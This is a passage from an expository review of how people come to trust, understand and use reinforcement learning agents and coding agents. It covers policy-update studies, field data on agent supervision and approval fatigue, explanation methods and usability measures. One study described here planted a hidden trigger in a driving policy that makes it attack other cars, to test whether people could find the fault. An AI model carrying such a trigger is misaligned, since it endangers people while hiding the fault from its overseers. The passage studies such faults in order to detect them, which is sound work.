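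The researchers counted a choice as correct if the participant picked the policy that scored higher on average across 18 boards. They also checked which policy was better on the feedback board alone. The groups that saw the original board and the most different board compare as follows:

| | Saw the original board | Saw the most different board |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful updates, judged on the original board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
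| Harmful updates, judged across 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

People who saw the original board accepted 58% of the harmful updates. They were good at judging whether the agent now did better in the situation their demonstration had corrected. In the control group, updates improved the score on that board in 74% of comparisons, but improved the average across boards in only 65%. Accepting every update would therefore have been right about two-thirds of the time, which may be why people lean towards accepting, but it would also have let through every harmful one.

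Satisfaction ratings did not reflect this. Ratings of the explanations averaged 4.98 with the original board, 4.90 with the most different board and 4.61 with a random one, and the differences were not significant. People who saw the original board even rated the demonstration significantly higher for how well it showed the effect of their feedback. It probably did show that effect better, but they needed different information to choose.

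The results for trust itself were weaker. After all five rounds, participants chose whether to play a round for a bonus themselves or have the agent play it. Delegation was highest among those who had seen the most different boards. With one-sided tests, the difference was significant against the random-board group (p = 0.02), but not against the original-board group (p = 0.068) or the control group (p = 0.078). More delegation isn't necessarily better, since participants in every group rated the agent as less skilled than themselves on average. A more telling result is that people who delegated had better agents than those who didn't, but only in the group that saw the most different boards. Because participants made the delegation choice only once, the study can't show how trust changed from one update to the next.

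The agent also never learned from anyone's corrections. For each update, the program picked a policy from a small bank trained in advance by reinforcement learning with different reward weights. These policies differed systematically, whereas a real update might change behaviour more subtly or in odder ways.

Choosing the board is harder outside an experiment too. To find where two policies' scores differ most, the program needs the user's reward, and with that reward it could calculate which policy is better. A designer without it could look for situations in which the policies act differently, but some of those differences won't matter to the user. The board where the scores differ most can also mislead. If an update gains half a point on each of 17 boards and loses 5 points on the last one, it is better on average, but the demonstration will show the one board where it is worse. That board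 might still be the right one to show an owner with heirloom cups, who may care more about a rare large loss than about the average.

### Supervision in the field

Companies that run language-model agents have records of how people supervise these agents over months, which no laboratory can match. None of these records isolates the effect of the models' reinforcement learning. The largest published analyses cover agents that write software.

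Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, a program in which the company's models read files, edit code and run commands. At the time, it asked the user to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

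A model with a single trust score would have trouble with this, since approving everything suggests high trust and interrupting suggests low trust. Anthropic explains it as a change in how people supervise the agent. Someone who approves each step has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. People also interrupted for many reasons, most often to supply missing context or a correction (32%), but also because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%) or because they had already got enough help (7%).

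*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions from public software projects, found interruptions in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, with no clear change over time. This is compatible with Anthropic's figures, because the average can stay steady even as individuals change if new users keep arriving. Users corrected the agent or rejected its work far more often, after about 46% of prompts. According to the project's updated website, SWE-chat (2026), the share of sessions in which an agent wrote at least 99% of the final code rose from 18.3% in February to 52.6% in early September.

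Developers describe supervision that these counts don't include. In the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 65% wanted it to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that oversight starts while people configure the agent and plan the work, and continues when they verify the results. Someone who approves every action without reading it may have set strict limits beforehand and may test everything afterwards.

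Users may approve an agent's request without judging it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check to replace these requests, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Still, the pattern looks much more like fatigue than growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that asking for permission does not ensure that people understand the request.

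### Why logs can't isolate trust

Anthropic reads the gradual rise in automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust". That may be part of it, but several other changes would leave the same record. Suppose a developer checks an action only if the expected cost of not checking is more than the minute it takes:

cost of not checking = (1 − b) × k × L

Here b is her belief that the action is sound, k is the share of mistakes that only a check in advance would catch, and L is the time such a mistake would waste. She starts with b = 95%, k = 0.5 and L = 60 minutes.

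| What changes | Cost of not checking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 minutes |
| She comes to trust the same agent more (b = 97%) | 0.9 minutes |
| A new model makes fewer mistakes, and she notices (b = 97%) | 0.9 minutes |
| She learns to write tests that catch mistakes later (k = 0.3) | 0.9 minutes |
| She gives the agent less risky work (L = 30 minutes) | 0.75 minutes |

Any one of these changes would lead her to stop checking, and the log would record the same switch to automatic approval. Even when b has risen, we can't tell from the log whether she was right to raise it.

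All these things were changing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a prompt from someone with expert knowledge of the task set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Users' choice of tasks also shifted. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift among users of OpenAI's Codex. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, which makes it harder to watch each agent closely.

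Improvement in the model is the hardest explanation to rule out. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic points out that the increase was smooth, whereas better models should have caused a jump at each release. But people need time to discover what a new version can do, so better models would also produce a smooth increase if users learned slowly. In the cup robot example, trust took hundreds of trips to adjust to a sudden improvement. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, and a more capable agent would explain both changes.

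The mix of users in the data also changes. Anthropic's curve covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Suppose 20% of new users always approve automatically and the rest never do. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second become heavy users, 43% of heavy users will approve automatically (0.12 / 0.28), although nobody has changed their habits. In August 2026 Anthropic began making automatic checking the default for new sessions on several plans, so a later fall in manual approvals could mean only that people kept the default.

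A comparison group can rule out some of these explanations. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after their projects adopted coding agents. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers on projects without agents. The agents therefore probably didn't cause the change, which could otherwise be mistaken for growing complacency.

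To measure how a new version affects trust, a company could give it to a random half of its users a few weeks early and ask both halves to predict whether the agent would succeed at the same set of tasks. The difference between the halves would show the effect of the new version, and changes among those who kept the old one would show the effect of time and experience. It could be difficult to find people willing to work with the less attractive version. When METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment on how much AI speeds up developers, a growing number declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI.

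## Understandability

Comparing a user's predictions about an agent with what the agent then does shows how well she understands it. Understandability is how well a person can work out what an agent will do, what it is after and where it will fail. Researchers test it by setting people tasks such as these:

- predict the agent's next action in a new situation (forward simulation)
- identify the goal the agent is pursuing
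- choose the better of two agents
- foresee a situation in which the agent will fail

Someone can do well at one task and badly at another. After a week, the owner of the cup robot could probably predict its route every time without knowing that it breaks one cup in ten.

### Seeing how an agent works

Transparency is how much of an agent's workings a person can see. In *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), interpretability means that the model itself is simple enough to follow, while explainability covers methods that account for a model's decisions after training. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found no agreed definition of explainability. One definition it reports, the degree to which people can consistently predict a model's results, is close to understandability.

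Understandability depends on the person as well as the agent. The cup robot's table of value estimates is transparent, but an owner who doesn't know what the numbers mean couldn't use it to predict the robot's moves.

People's sense that they understand a system does not always match how well they can predict it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people learned to predict how a simulated classifier, which had not learned from reward, would label line charts. Highlighting was meant to mark the part of each chart that determined the label. It was fully correct for one group and 85%, 70% or 55% correct for the others. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the labels of 20 more without feedback. Their ratings of the explanations and of their own understanding were related to their accuracy only in the group whose highlighting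 was fully correct.

Some participants predicted the labels accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. They would pass a test of forward simulation but might fail on charts where their pattern and the classifier's led to different labels.

### Explaining a single decision

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the agent's action. Some methods compute this influence by altering one part of the image at a time and recording how much the output changes. Others use Shapley values from cooperative game theory, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be revealed.

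Suppose a delivery robot takes the long route 20% of the time overall. This figure is 60% if we know only that the floor is wet, 10% if we know only that the battery is low, and 40% if we know both.

wet floor: ((60 − 20) + (40 − 10)) / 2 = +35 points

low battery: ((10 − 20) + (40 − 60)) / 2 = −15 points

Together, the two effects account for the rise from 20% to 40%. With 16 features there are 65,536 combinations to consider, so programs usually approximate the answer.

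A saliency map shows where the important information is, but not how the agent uses it. In Pac-Man, the agent may be fleeing a highlighted ghost or about to eat it. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers typically make these maps for one agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye, which makes it easy to settle on a plausible but mistaken explanation.

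Reward decomposition deals with the agent's reasons more directly. The agent keeps a separate value estimate for each part of its reward, and the estimates add up to the total. For the cup robot's two routes, they are:

| | Moves | Delivery | Broken cups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | −1.9 | 9 | −2 | 5.1 |
| Long route | −6 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

The short route saves 4.1 points on moves and loses 3 through accidents. An owner with heirloom cups could immediately see which column she disagrees with.

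A counterfactual explanation describes a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently. For example, if the wet tile caused a slip on 14% of crossings instead of 10%, the short route would be worth 3.9 points and the cup robot would take the long one. Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, describe an early example, a program from 1994 that explained a simulated fighter pilot's decisions by returning to the moment of each decision and varying the situation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) cites controlled studies in which counterfactuals improved people's understanding of agents, but notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactuals only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

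### Policies written as decision trees

A decision tree replaces the agent's neural network with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the next tile wet?" Qian and colleagues build one in three steps:

1. Run the trained agent for 1,000 episodes.
2. Record every situation it meets and the action it takes.
3. Fit a tree that predicts the action from the situation.

In experiments with two Atari games and a physics simulation, decision trees generally imitated the agents better than two simpler kinds of model. But the games' screens are too complex to use directly, so a neural network first reduces each one to 16 numbers. Anyone can follow a branch that tests whether the seventh number is above 0.3, but a player learns nothing from it until someone works out what that number represents.

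The tree is also only a copy of the agent. Qian and colleagues tested comprehension by showing people a tree and asking what the agent would do. This tests whether people can follow the tree, but it shows that they understand the original agent only where the two act alike. A tree that matches the agent in 99% of situations could still be wrong about the most important one, such as what the robot does at the top of the stairs.

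### Choosing what to show

A policy summary lets people watch the agent itself, in a small set of clips. The difficulty is choosing the clips, since most of what an agent does is uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose them with an importance score:

importance of a state = value of the best action − value of the worst action

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use a variant that subtracts the average value of all the actions instead of the worst. Here are both scores for a robot with four possible moves, where −21 means that it falls and breaks the cup:

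| Robot's position | Values of the four moves | Best − worst | Best − average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 6, 5.5, 5.2, 5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Beside the stairs | 6, 5.5, 5, −21 | 27 | 7.1 |
| Narrow landing | 6, −21, −21, −21 | 27 | 20.3 |

Both scores rank the open floor last. Only the average distinguishes the landing, where three of the four moves end in a fall, from the position beside the stairs, where only one does. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their score may not suit agents with many possible actions, because a terrible action that the agent would never consider can make an ordinary situation look important.

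The HIGHLIGHTS program runs the agent through 50 simulated games and keeps the five most important moments, each in a clip of 40 consecutive states. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids showing near-identical moments. It compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one if the new moment is more important.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three agents that had learned a version of Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better one. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. For example, multiplying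 the odds by 2.4 would raise a success rate of 60% to about 78%. The opening clips misled people about the easiest pair, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early in the game.

In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest pair. In the first experiment, people compared the middle and best agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary are unaware of what it leaves out.

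The importance score comes from the agent's own value estimates, so it is unreliable when the agent is badly trained. A robot that hasn't learned that stairs are dangerous will give them a low score, and the summary will omit the clip its owner needs. The clips also don't show how often each situation comes up. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may behave alike in their most important moments but differ greatly overall, so separate summaries can hide the difference. This is why the study of policy updates showed people a board on which the old and new policies scored differently.

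People also have to generalise from the clips to situations they haven't seen. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) compares two ways of doing this. They might assume the agent will do what it did in the most similar clip, or they might infer its reward from the clips and work out what an agent with that reward would do (inverse reinforcement learning). Lage and colleagues found that people use different approaches in different contexts, and that a summary designed for the approach they are using can improve their predictions.

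In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), participants whose reasoning resembled inverse reinforcement learning predicted the robots' moves best. The robots followed optimal policies in small grid worlds, with mud and charging stations disguised as coloured shapes so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. The findings also suggest that people remember a policy better if they see incorrect demonstrations and explain their predictions aloud.

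### Critical states and taking control

Huang and colleagues call a state critical if the agent's own importance score for it is above a threshold, and they show users what the agent does in such states. A user who knows the task can then look for three kinds of error: a wrong action, a harmless situation that the agent treats as critical, and a dangerous one that it does not. For example, if none of a self-driving car's critical states include a person crossing the road away from a crosswalk, its passenger should be ready to brake for such a person.

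They first tested how people respond to each error, using the game Pong and hand-built sets of critical states. Among the 72 participants, seeing a wrong action clearly lowered trust. The other two errors did not significantly lower it, perhaps because people have to think of a missing situation themselves to notice it. Even after seeing only correct behaviour, almost half the participants would have taken over in a critical situation.

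The second study used two driving policies trained with reinforcement learning. One trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once every 700 time steps, and the other trained for 3,000 and crashed once every 640. The weaker policy failed in a few simple situations that the other could handle. Sixty people saw either ten critical states from each policy, a one-minute video of each policy, or each policy's behaviour in random states. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations.

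Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the weaker policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). They were also less likely to take control overall, so the critical states had not simply made them more cautious. Their trust ratings also favoured the better policy, but not significantly, so a questionnaire alone would have missed most of the benefit. But the main analysis pooled seven dangerous situations, so it doesn't show whether people foresaw which ones the weaker policy would get wrong.

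### Letting people ask

With HIGHLIGHTS and critical states, a program decides what people see, whereas *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users choose. The system shows clips of a simulated car that learned to drive on a four-lane highway by reinforcement learning. Users describe the clips they want through drop-down menus, which allow 30,000 different requests, such as "starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4". The system translates the request into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for stating that something happens "always", "eventually" or "until" something else does. It then searches a library of recorded driving for clips that satisfy the formula.

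Amitai and colleagues analysed responses from 38 of 40 participants without special training. The participants matched requests to clips and descriptions well above chance on all six questions, and about 90% answered correctly on four of them.

In the harder test, thirteen graduate students tried to find a hidden fault. The researchers had combined two learned policies so that the car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and from then on tried to hit other cars. The students watched two examples and suggested what might trigger the change. Eight then investigated with the query system, and five with 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. An exact answer scored 3 points, a list of guesses that included the exact answer scored 2, and a partly correct answer scored 1.

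| | Score before investigating | Final score | Exact final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query system | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4 of 8 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

These scores exaggerate the difference. The final answer had to be a single guess, so nobody could score 2 on it. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV users started with 2 points, so their scores had to rise to 3 or fall to 1 or 0. With 13 people, the difference between four out of eight and one out of five could also easily be due to chance.

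The students' methods are more informative. To test whether lane 2 mattered, one of them requested clips of the car above another car in lane 2, then clips of it above another car in any lane. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV users could not request clips, and three of them abandoned the correct answer for a vaguer one. A fixed summary can suggest what might be wrong with an agent, but people can test the suggestion much more easily if they can look for counterexamples. Amitai and colleagues propose showing people a summary first, then letting them search for clips.

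### The case for objective measures

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should judge an explanation by what it enables people to do. Many studies of explanations involve no users at all, and those that do often just ask people whether an explanation was clear or satisfying. The answers reveal opinions, which also depend on who the participants are and how the researchers word the questions. An explanation that people like may not help them find a fault. Gyevnar and Towers propose several tasks with answers that researchers can check:

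| Task | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Easy to check in almost any environment | People may guess it, and it reveals little about long-term plans |
| Identify the overall goal | Easy to measure | Requires several agents trained with different rewards |
| Identify the next sub-goal | Suits long tasks | Researchers don't agree on what a sub-goal is |
| Say what change would alter the action | Easy to check in almost any environment | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |

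If a test asks people to predict the agent's next action, the explanation must not state that action. Someone who reads "the agent will go left" can predict the action without understanding the agent, so that explanation needs a different test. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, because people may do equally well without one.

They still want researchers to ask for people's opinions. Whether people like an explanation may affect whether they use it, and comparing their confidence with their accuracy can reveal false confidence. Someone with a strong but mistaken belief about an agent may be worse off than someone who knows they have seen no explanation.

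### Four goals for Ms. Pacman

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, put the goal test into practice. They used deep reinforcement learning to train four agents on the same game, Ms. Pacman, with different rewards:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each
- **Survive:** half a point for each time step alive
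- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for each time step alive

The 100 online participants each answered 16 questions, four for each type of explanation. Each question showed a moment in the game and an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and participants chose which of the four goals they thought the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Participants also rated each type of explanation from 1 to 5.

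| Explanation | Correct | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Its next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the agent's goal almost as well from its next action as from the video, but with the next action they identified the goal only slightly more often than chance. The reward forecast ranked second for accuracy but last on every rating. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between people's accuracy and their ratings of ease or understanding.

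Only the video beat guessing for all four goals, with accuracy from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. The forecast's average depends heavily on one goal, losing a life, which people got right 50.5% of the time. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus sign. Their average for the other three was about 30%. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People seem to have had their own ideas about which parts of the screen would matter for each goal, and these differed from the parts the neural network relied on most.

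Confidence in individual answers was a better guide to accuracy, but only for the video. Excluding five answers marked "very unconfident", accuracy with the video rose steadily from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. For descriptions of the next action, "very confident" answers were right only 21% of the time.

These results have several limits. Four questions per explanation are too few to measure an individual's understanding, and some participants said the task or the explanations confused them. The survey also had no attention checks after the introduction. The agents sometimes pursued their goals poorly, so noticing an agent's mistake could lead a participant to misjudge its goal. Towers and colleagues say that if they repeated the study, they would ask more questions per explanation and add attention checks. They also say that stronger training might make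 the agents' behaviour easier to explain.

The choice of test also favours some explanations. Saliency maps and next-action descriptions concern a single decision, so it's not surprising that they reveal little about a long-term goal. They might do better in a test of what the agent had noticed. The study also had no group that watched a random clip of the agent playing, so the video may have succeeded because watching an agent is a good way to learn its goal, whether or not the clip shows a similar situation.

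### When ratings are informative

The experiment by Baer and colleagues used a different task and no reinforcement learning, but it supports the main finding. In both studies, people's own judgements tracked their accuracy only with the best explanation. This limits how useful the judgements are, because a researcher who asks for them usually doesn't yet know whether the explanation is any good.

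Users' ratings of explanations may partly measure trust. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites earlier research in which how explainable people found a system correlated strongly with their trust in it, but only modestly with their accuracy at the task. If so, a designer who refines an explanation until users rate it highly could increase their trust without improving their understanding, and so cause overtrust.

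People's opinions sometimes agree with their performance. People preferred HIGHLIGHTS to random clips and chose better agents with it, and those who used the query system were more satisfied and slightly more successful. In both cases, an objective test was needed to show that the ratings were right.

Practice has been slow to change. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, explain a strategy game agent with diagrams of causes and effects, such as how the number of workers affects the number of attacking units. They computed how faithful the diagrams were, but relied on experts' feedback to judge whether people found them useful. *BXRL* (2026), which proposes explaining an agent's recurring patterns of behaviour, calls it an open question whether such explanations improve human understanding, and repeats Gyevnar and Towers's call for objective tests. Researchers have also used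 the goal test with language models. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), 20 people read sets of four responses and chose which of four objectives best described the trend in each set.

Average accuracy can hide large differences between people. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted well above chance. Less accurate highlighting reduced the number who did well, rather than making everyone slightly worse. In the Ms. Pacman study, 44 of the 100 participants identified at least three of the four goals from videos, compared with about five expected from guessing, while nine identified none. Each participant answered so few questions that it is hard to tell which of those nine misunderstood the videos and which were unlucky.

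## Usability

Researchers assess usability separately from understanding. The owner of the cup robot, for example, might be able to predict everything it does and still need half a minute to find the button that stops it. Most of the definitions and questionnaires they use for usability come from research on ordinary products, services and software.

### The standard definition

*Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018) defines usability as the extent to which particular users can use a system in a particular context to achieve particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness includes how accurately and completely they achieve the goals. Efficiency includes the time, effort, money and materials they spend. Satisfaction includes their physical, cognitive and emotional responses.

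The standard treats usability as an outcome of use rather than an attribute of the product. Suppose the cup robot takes three seconds to reach the wet tile. Its owner can stop it within two seconds if her phone is in her hand, but she needs ten if the phone is in her bag. The robot and the app are the same in both cases, but she can prevent the accident only when the phone is in her hand.

People do several different things with a reinforcement learning agent, and each calls for its own measurements:

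| Activity | Effectiveness | Efficiency | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching it | Whether it learns what the teacher wanted | Corrections and minutes needed | Willingness to teach it again |
| Supervising it | Share of failures noticed in time | Attention needed per day | Strain or boredom |
| Reading its explanations | Correct predictions | Seconds per answer | Ratings of the explanation |
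| Stopping it | Share of stops that prevent harm | Time from decision to stop | Feeling of control |

A robot may be pleasant to teach but hard to stop. ISO also counts infrequent use as part of usability, which matters here because an owner may need the stop button only once a year and has to remember where it is.

Usability differs from usefulness, which depends on whether the system helps with something the person needs. Someone who never drinks tea could operate the cup robot perfectly and have no use for it. Usability also differs from understandability. An engineer could work out every move from the robot's table of value estimates, but if she needs ten minutes per move, the table is a poor tool for supervising the robot. Conversely, an owner can send the robot out with one tap without knowing which route it will take.

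### Questionnaires, workload, time and errors

The best-known questionnaire is the System Usability Scale, which the engineer John Brooke introduced in 1986. By 2014, more than 1,200 published tests had used it, according to *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2014), a page on a US government website. People rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Odd-numbered statements are favourable and earn the rating minus 1. Even-numbered statements are unfavourable and earn 5 minus the rating. Here is how the cup robot's owner might answer, with the statements paraphrased:

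| Statement | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 5 | 4 |
| 4. I would need technical help | 3 | 2 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 4 | 3 |
| 8. It is awkward to use | 1 | 4 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
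| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 4 | 1 |

The points add up to 29, and multiplying by 2.5 gives a score of 72.5 out of 100, which is not a percentage. According to *System Usability Scale (SUS) Score Calculator*, a web page that does the arithmetic, scores over 68 are above average. Some researchers also report statements 4 and 10 separately as a measure of how easy the system is to learn. The owner, who likes the robot now but had trouble getting started, would score 37.5 on those two alone and about 81 on the other eight.

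The HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), a review of the questionnaire for researchers in human-robot interaction, notes that Brooke's original 1996 paper reported no test of reliability or validity. The questionnaire's ten statements also measure only users' opinions, not performance, such as how many errors a robot makes.

The Technology Acceptance Model (Davis, 1989) aims to predict whether people will adopt a technology. Its central ideas are perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) uses a version with 16 statements, which also cover attitude, intention to use and trust. The paper adapts this version from research on online services, replacing "e-service" with "explainable agent". It also discusses an explanation's actual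 usefulness, meaning how well it helps people predict the agent, which is a test of understandability.

Workload scales measure how hard people found a task. The NASA Task Load Index, for example, has separate ratings for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Researchers can also estimate the workload of an explanation from its size, such as the number of features it mentions or the length of a path through a decision tree. This method needs no participants, but it doesn't account for differences in how easily people understand the same diagram.

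Time and errors are the most direct measures of efficiency and effectiveness. They need to be interpreted together, because someone who gives up after ten seconds records a short time without having given an answer.

### Usability as a requirement

*Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das et al., 2024) argues that reinforcement learning always involves people, even when the finished agent works alone. Someone must define the task, guide the learning, judge the policy and deploy the agent. The people involved change from machine learning specialists to domain experts and finally to end users, who have the least technical knowledge and the least time.

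For end users, Retzlaff and colleagues adapt well-known rules of interface design into requirements for the agent:

- **Keep the load on memory low.** Explanations should be simple and arrive in real time. If a self-driving car explains itself several seconds late, the moment to intervene has passed.
- **Let experienced users take shortcuts.** Explanations should appear on request, and users should be able to turn them off.
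- **Make errors easy to handle and keep the user in control.** A warning light could show when the agent is uncertain. A check at start-up, like the one on a car's dashboard, could show that it has understood its situation.

Experts generally use keyboards, sliders and game controllers to give an agent feedback, while non-experts prefer more natural methods, such as a camera that reads their facial expressions. An agent can help the person teaching it by moving more slowly when it is uncertain, which shows where feedback would be most useful.

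These requirements are plausible, but the researchers based them on general design rules and their own judgement and did not test them on users. Retzlaff and colleagues found that few existing explanation methods are suitable for end users. They also do not specify how often a warning light should come on.

### A budget for the operator's attention

Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, propose a numerical limit. They ran a competition in which programs managed a simulated electricity network and could send an alarm to a human operator when they expected to fail. Too many alarms would wear the operator out, and too few would leave her unprepared. Each program therefore had an attention budget, which changed every five minutes:

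after an alarm: new budget = budget − 1

otherwise: new budget = budget + 1.5/288, up to a maximum of 3

There are 288 five-minute steps in a day, so the budget recovers by 1.5 a day. A program with a full budget can send three alarms in a row. It then has to wait 16 hours before it can send another.

Alarms made up 30% of the overall score and the cost of running the network made up 70%. A program earned the full 100 alarm points if it avoided a blackout. If a blackout happened, an alarm counted only if it came 10 to 60 minutes beforehand. It earned the most points at 35 minutes, which would give an operator time to study the problem. Naming the wrong area, out of three, cut the points by a third. A program lost 200 points if a blackout happened without a valid alarm.

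The competition attracted 100 participants. The two best programs each kept the network running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. Of its eight failures, the winner sent a valid alarm in five, and the runner-up did so in four. The winner also sent fewer alarms, 0.63 a day against the runner-up's 0.78, and had too little budget for another alarm only 1.5% of the time, compared with 10%. In one scenario, the runner-up used up its budget on an alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, which was too early to count, so it couldn't send another.

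A further experiment suggests that failures become harder to predict as an agent improves. Marot and colleagues attached the same simple alarm rule to an agent that did nothing and to one that took expert corrective action. The rule gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios for the passive agent but in only 10 for the expert one. Adding a forecast of what would happen if a line failed raised these figures to 21 and 13. An overloaded network will soon collapse if left alone, but a competent agent often rescues it, so an overload alone does not reliably predict failure.

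No operator took part in any of this. The budget is an assumption about attention, and a false alarm uses as much of it as one that prevents a blackout, although a real operator would probably resent only the false alarm. The winning programs relied mostly on fixed rules for their alarms. The winner combined learned components with simulation, and the runner-up was mainly an expert system, so the results don't show that an agent can learn by reinforcement when to interrupt someone. The proposal is valuable because it makes the operator's effort part of the agent's score, since an agent rewarded for warning people would otherwise have no reason to limit its warnings.

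### Four ways to explain one policy

Tambwekar and Gombolay tested whether people predict an agent best with the explanation they like best. They recruited 231 people online and showed them a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. Each person received one of four explanations of the car's policy:

- a decision tree
- a paragraph of text generated from the tree
- a modified text with simpler wording and indentation
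- a program made of if-else statements

All four versions contained the same rules and described the policy exactly, so differences in the results should come from the format. A workload measure that counted only the rules would rate the four versions as equal.

Participants first watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed. Next, they watched four eight-second clips, and after each they chose what the car would do next from five options and rated their confidence. They then repeated the predictions with the explanation in front of them, and finally filled in the questionnaire. The main score was:

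score = Σ (confidence × result) after the explanation − Σ (confidence × result) before it

The result is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 0.2 to 1. Suppose someone gets two of the four predictions right without the explanation and three right with it, always with a confidence of 0.6. Her total rises from 0 to 1.2, so her score is 1.2. Greater confidence alone can also raise the score. If she gets three right both times and her confidence rises from 0.4 to 0.8, she scores 0.8 without making any more correct predictions.

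People predicted the car's behaviour best with the decision tree. In the fitted model, they got 1.3 more of the four questions right with the tree than with the modified text, and 1.1 more than with the basic text. On the combined score, the tree beat the modified text by 2.5 points and the program beat it by 1.4, though some of the program's lead could be due to confidence. The tree probably did better because its reader only has to answer three yes-or-no questions to reach an action, whereas a reader of the text first has to find the relevant sentences.

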